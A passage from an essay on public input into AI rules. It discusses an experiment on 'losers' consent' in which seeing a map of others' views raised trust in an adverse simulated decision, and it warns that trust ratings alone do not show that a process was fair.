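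Whether people accept a fair process when they lose is partly an empirical question. Political scientists call this acceptance "losers' consent". It matters for nearly everyone in an exercise like CCAI, because with 95 ideas at 85% support, the average person loses on about 14.

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, ran a randomised experiment on losers' consent with 181 people in the United States. Participants voted on three proposals about work, including a $30 minimum wage, and then saw a simulated decision that always went against them. Before the decision, some explored a map of other people's predicted positions, with recordings and excerpts from interviews about those people's experiences. An AI system had also interviewed some participants.

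Seeing the map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, both large effects. The effect on willingness to comply was about half as large, at 0.34, and less certain (p = 0.06). Seeing the map had no meaningful effect on people's support for the policies. So people seem to have trusted the process more without changing their minds about the policies, which is what Gabriel's argument requires.

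People who gave an interview felt more heard, but this did not help in the same way. The map increased their trust much less, with its estimated effect falling from 0.71 to 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so reacted more strongly when they lost. A convener who invites people to write statements and then rejects most of them could meet a similar reaction, though a simulated vote on workplace policies differs from setting real rules for a chatbot.

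The experiment also shows why a convener shouldn't treat trust as proof of a fair process. To make the map match the decision, the researchers selected profiles so that average support appeared to go against each participant. People who saw this map trusted the outcome more than people who saw no map. The method was reasonable for an experiment on losing, but a convener could do the same dishonestly and get equally good ratings. Surveys of trust can show whether participants accept a process, but outsiders need the votes, the rules and the dates on which the convener chose the rules to judge whether it deserves that acceptance.
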